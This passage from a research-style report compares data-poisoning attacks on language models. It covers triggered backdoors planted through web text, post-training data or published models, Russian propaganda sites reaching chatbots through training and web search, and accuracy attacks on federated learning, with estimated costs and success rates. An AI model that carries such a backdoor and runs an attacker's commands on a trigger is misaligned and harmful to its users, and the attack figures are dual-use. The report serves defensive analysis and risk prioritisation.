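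This comparison makes false claims look easier to plant than they are, because 250 short comments would probably not change a model's preferences much. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, an 11-point shift took about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or around 10,000 comments of the length they tested. That would require nearly 8 million attempts, or 12 million if the developer paraphrased the pages. A pro-Russian network of websites already publishes millions of articles a year, so a well-funded attacker could write that much.

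### Propaganda sites and chatbots

The Pravda network is the most widely discussed candidate for real-world data poisoning. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that it publishes more than 3 million articles a year in dozens of languages, on pages so awkward to read that they do not seem meant for people. Centrum.cz's Czech report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an analysis by the broadcaster NDR, which found that Pravda's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years and that about 80% of its sources were Telegram channels.

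Leaked documents give some evidence of intent. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. One proposal for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages, along with monthly edits meant to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents do not establish that these plans worked, and they leave the method unclear. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, writes that the agency planned reference sites to be included in training datasets, while an expert quoted by Glavcom describes an indirect attempt to reach chatbots through search engines.

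Propaganda on a website counts as data poisoning only if the model learned from it in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a propaganda site can influence an answer without having changed the model. The developer can stop this by blocking the site, but a claim learned in training may remain until the next model.

Studies of chatbots' answers differ enormously in their results, partly because the researchers chose different questions:

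- PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. They repeated the stories 33% of the time.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers topics with little mainstream coverage. Two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each.
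- InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) relays a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported the claims, and 52% refuted them.
- In the NDR test that Centrum.cz describes, chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in 2 of 30 queries.

Questions about known false stories or neglected topics show how badly a chatbot can do, but not how often ordinary users get bad answers. The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplied several rough estimates to get that figure, including Ukraine's share of Google searches as a stand-in for its share of chatbot questions, so the total could be far too high or far too low.

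The best evidence suggests that web search is the cause. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share of answers citing such sources did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. GDI gives a similar explanation, and Demos calls the practice "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

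None of these results shows that propaganda has changed a model's parameters. Centrum.cz suggests that it easily could, citing the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size. But that experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, and a claim meant to appear without a trigger has to compete with whatever else the corpus contains on the subject. Researchers could test for an effect on training by turning web search off and comparing models trained before and after a campaign began. An effect is most likely on the neglected topics that GDI studied, where there would be little clean text to counteract the claims. Graf and colleagues make the same point about languages with little text online.

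### Lowering accuracy on a million phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that indiscriminate attacks are important, but their experiments suggest that these attacks rarely succeed in practice. Earlier work had assumed that attackers could control up to 25% of participants. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic limit for attackers who only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who break into the device and send false updates to the shared model, which goes beyond data poisoning. The table shows accuracy when the server averages all the updates.

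| Data | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned data lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, while false updates did much more damage with a tenth as many devices. Simple defences worked against both attacks. When the server limited the size of each update or used a similar rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of devices compromised. Limiting how much data each device contributes also worked well against poisoned data. In systems with up to 100 large participants, such as banks, data poisoning had no effect even when the server simply averaged the updates.

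The attack would also be expensive. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a cost of about $25 per phone, so 0.01% of a billion installations would cost $2.5 million before the attacker paid any engineers. They add that someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud or ransomware.

Small losses in accuracy can be hard to detect. A federated service may have no reliable benchmark, so its operator could believe that 80% accuracy is the best the model can do when it could have reached 85%. Such losses could therefore last a long time, and a competitor might find them worth causing.

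TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that openly hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless. At the inclusion rate above, activists would need to attempt around 3.5 billion comments to place 4.7 million documents, or 3% of a 260-billion-token corpus. They could publish on their own sites instead, but a developer who knows about the campaign can exclude those sites.

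### What officials and developers have said

Official warnings mostly treat poisoning as one problem and do not rank attackers' goals. ExecutiveGov cites a 2025 information sheet by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, which describes data security as important at every stage of an AI system's life. Ukraine's digital ministry is more specific and, according to PSM, has warned about LLM grooming and about false files planted in the document collections that companies connect to their chatbots. It proposes relying less on outside data by developing a Ukrainian language model trained on verified texts.

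Developers have responded differently to different attacks. According to ExecutiveGov, Anthropic said of the pretraining experiments, "Creating 250 malicious documents is trivial compared to creating millions." In reply to Demos, OpenAI said that ChatGPT cites its sources and filters harmful content, and that the company works to detect covert campaigns. Mistral said it was constantly improving its detection. InternetUA's account of both replies does not mention checking training data for propaganda.

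Microsoft's security researchers concentrate on post-training. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that a researcher planted a backdoor in an open-weight model for less than $100. An attacker who publishes a finished model does not have to get past anyone's data filters, but must persuade people to use it.

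### Where the disagreements lie

The table compares the main attacks. The numbers of attempts are based on the 0.13% inclusion rate and the assumption that the developer does not paraphrase the pages.

| Attack | Price | Access | Payoff | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered gibberish through web text | 250 documents | About 190,000 attempts | Model fails when the trigger appears | Low in ordinary tests, but filters may reject the text |
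| Triggered command through web text | 500,000 documents worked, and the minimum is unknown | Up to 385 million attempts | Control of a user's computer | Low in ordinary tests, higher if software checks each action |
| Triggered command through post-training data or a published model | About 1,000 conversations | The developer must accept the dataset or model | Control of a user's computer | Same as above |
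| Untriggered claim about one subject | Perhaps thousands of short texts | Millions of attempts | A small shift for everyone who asks | Open to anyone who asks the right question |
| Lower accuracy everywhere | A constant share of the data | Many devices, accounts or websites | Protest, or an advantage over a rival | High if the developer has a good benchmark |

Both sides of the debate over web-scale poisoning largely agree on how much it takes to make a model produce gibberish. They disagree about what an attacker would gain, because 250 documents have not yet produced a behaviour that an attacker could easily profit from. The most useful unknown is the smallest number of poisoned documents that can plant a command triggered by ordinary text. If 2,500 documents were enough, the attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts, which a determined group could manage. If it takes 500,000 documents,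 almost every attacker will find other routes easier.

Whether an attacker would use poisoning to mislead deployed models depends on how many victims he wants and how long he can wait. Someone who wants to compromise one company's agent this month has little reason to poison a corpus that a developer may not use for a year, because hiding instructions in an email would be quicker. But a backdoor planted in pretraining could reach every product built on the model, and removing it might require retraining the model. Such an attack is more likely to appeal to a government than to a criminal looking for quick money.

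On present evidence, most developers should probably protect post-training data and downloaded models first. Attacks on these need few examples, can lead to harmful actions and may be followed by little clean training to counteract them. Developers can also choose who supplies this data and these models, but they cannot choose everyone who publishes on the web. Triggered attacks on pretraining come next because of the damage they could do, although nobody has documented a real-world case. Propaganda is already reaching users, but for now it is mainly up to the people who run the chatbots' web search to address it.

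Indiscriminate attacks deserve more attention where a few contributors supply much of the data, or where a system retrains often on reports from the public. Limiting each contributor's influence takes little effort in these systems, and it also makes attacks with a narrower goal harder.
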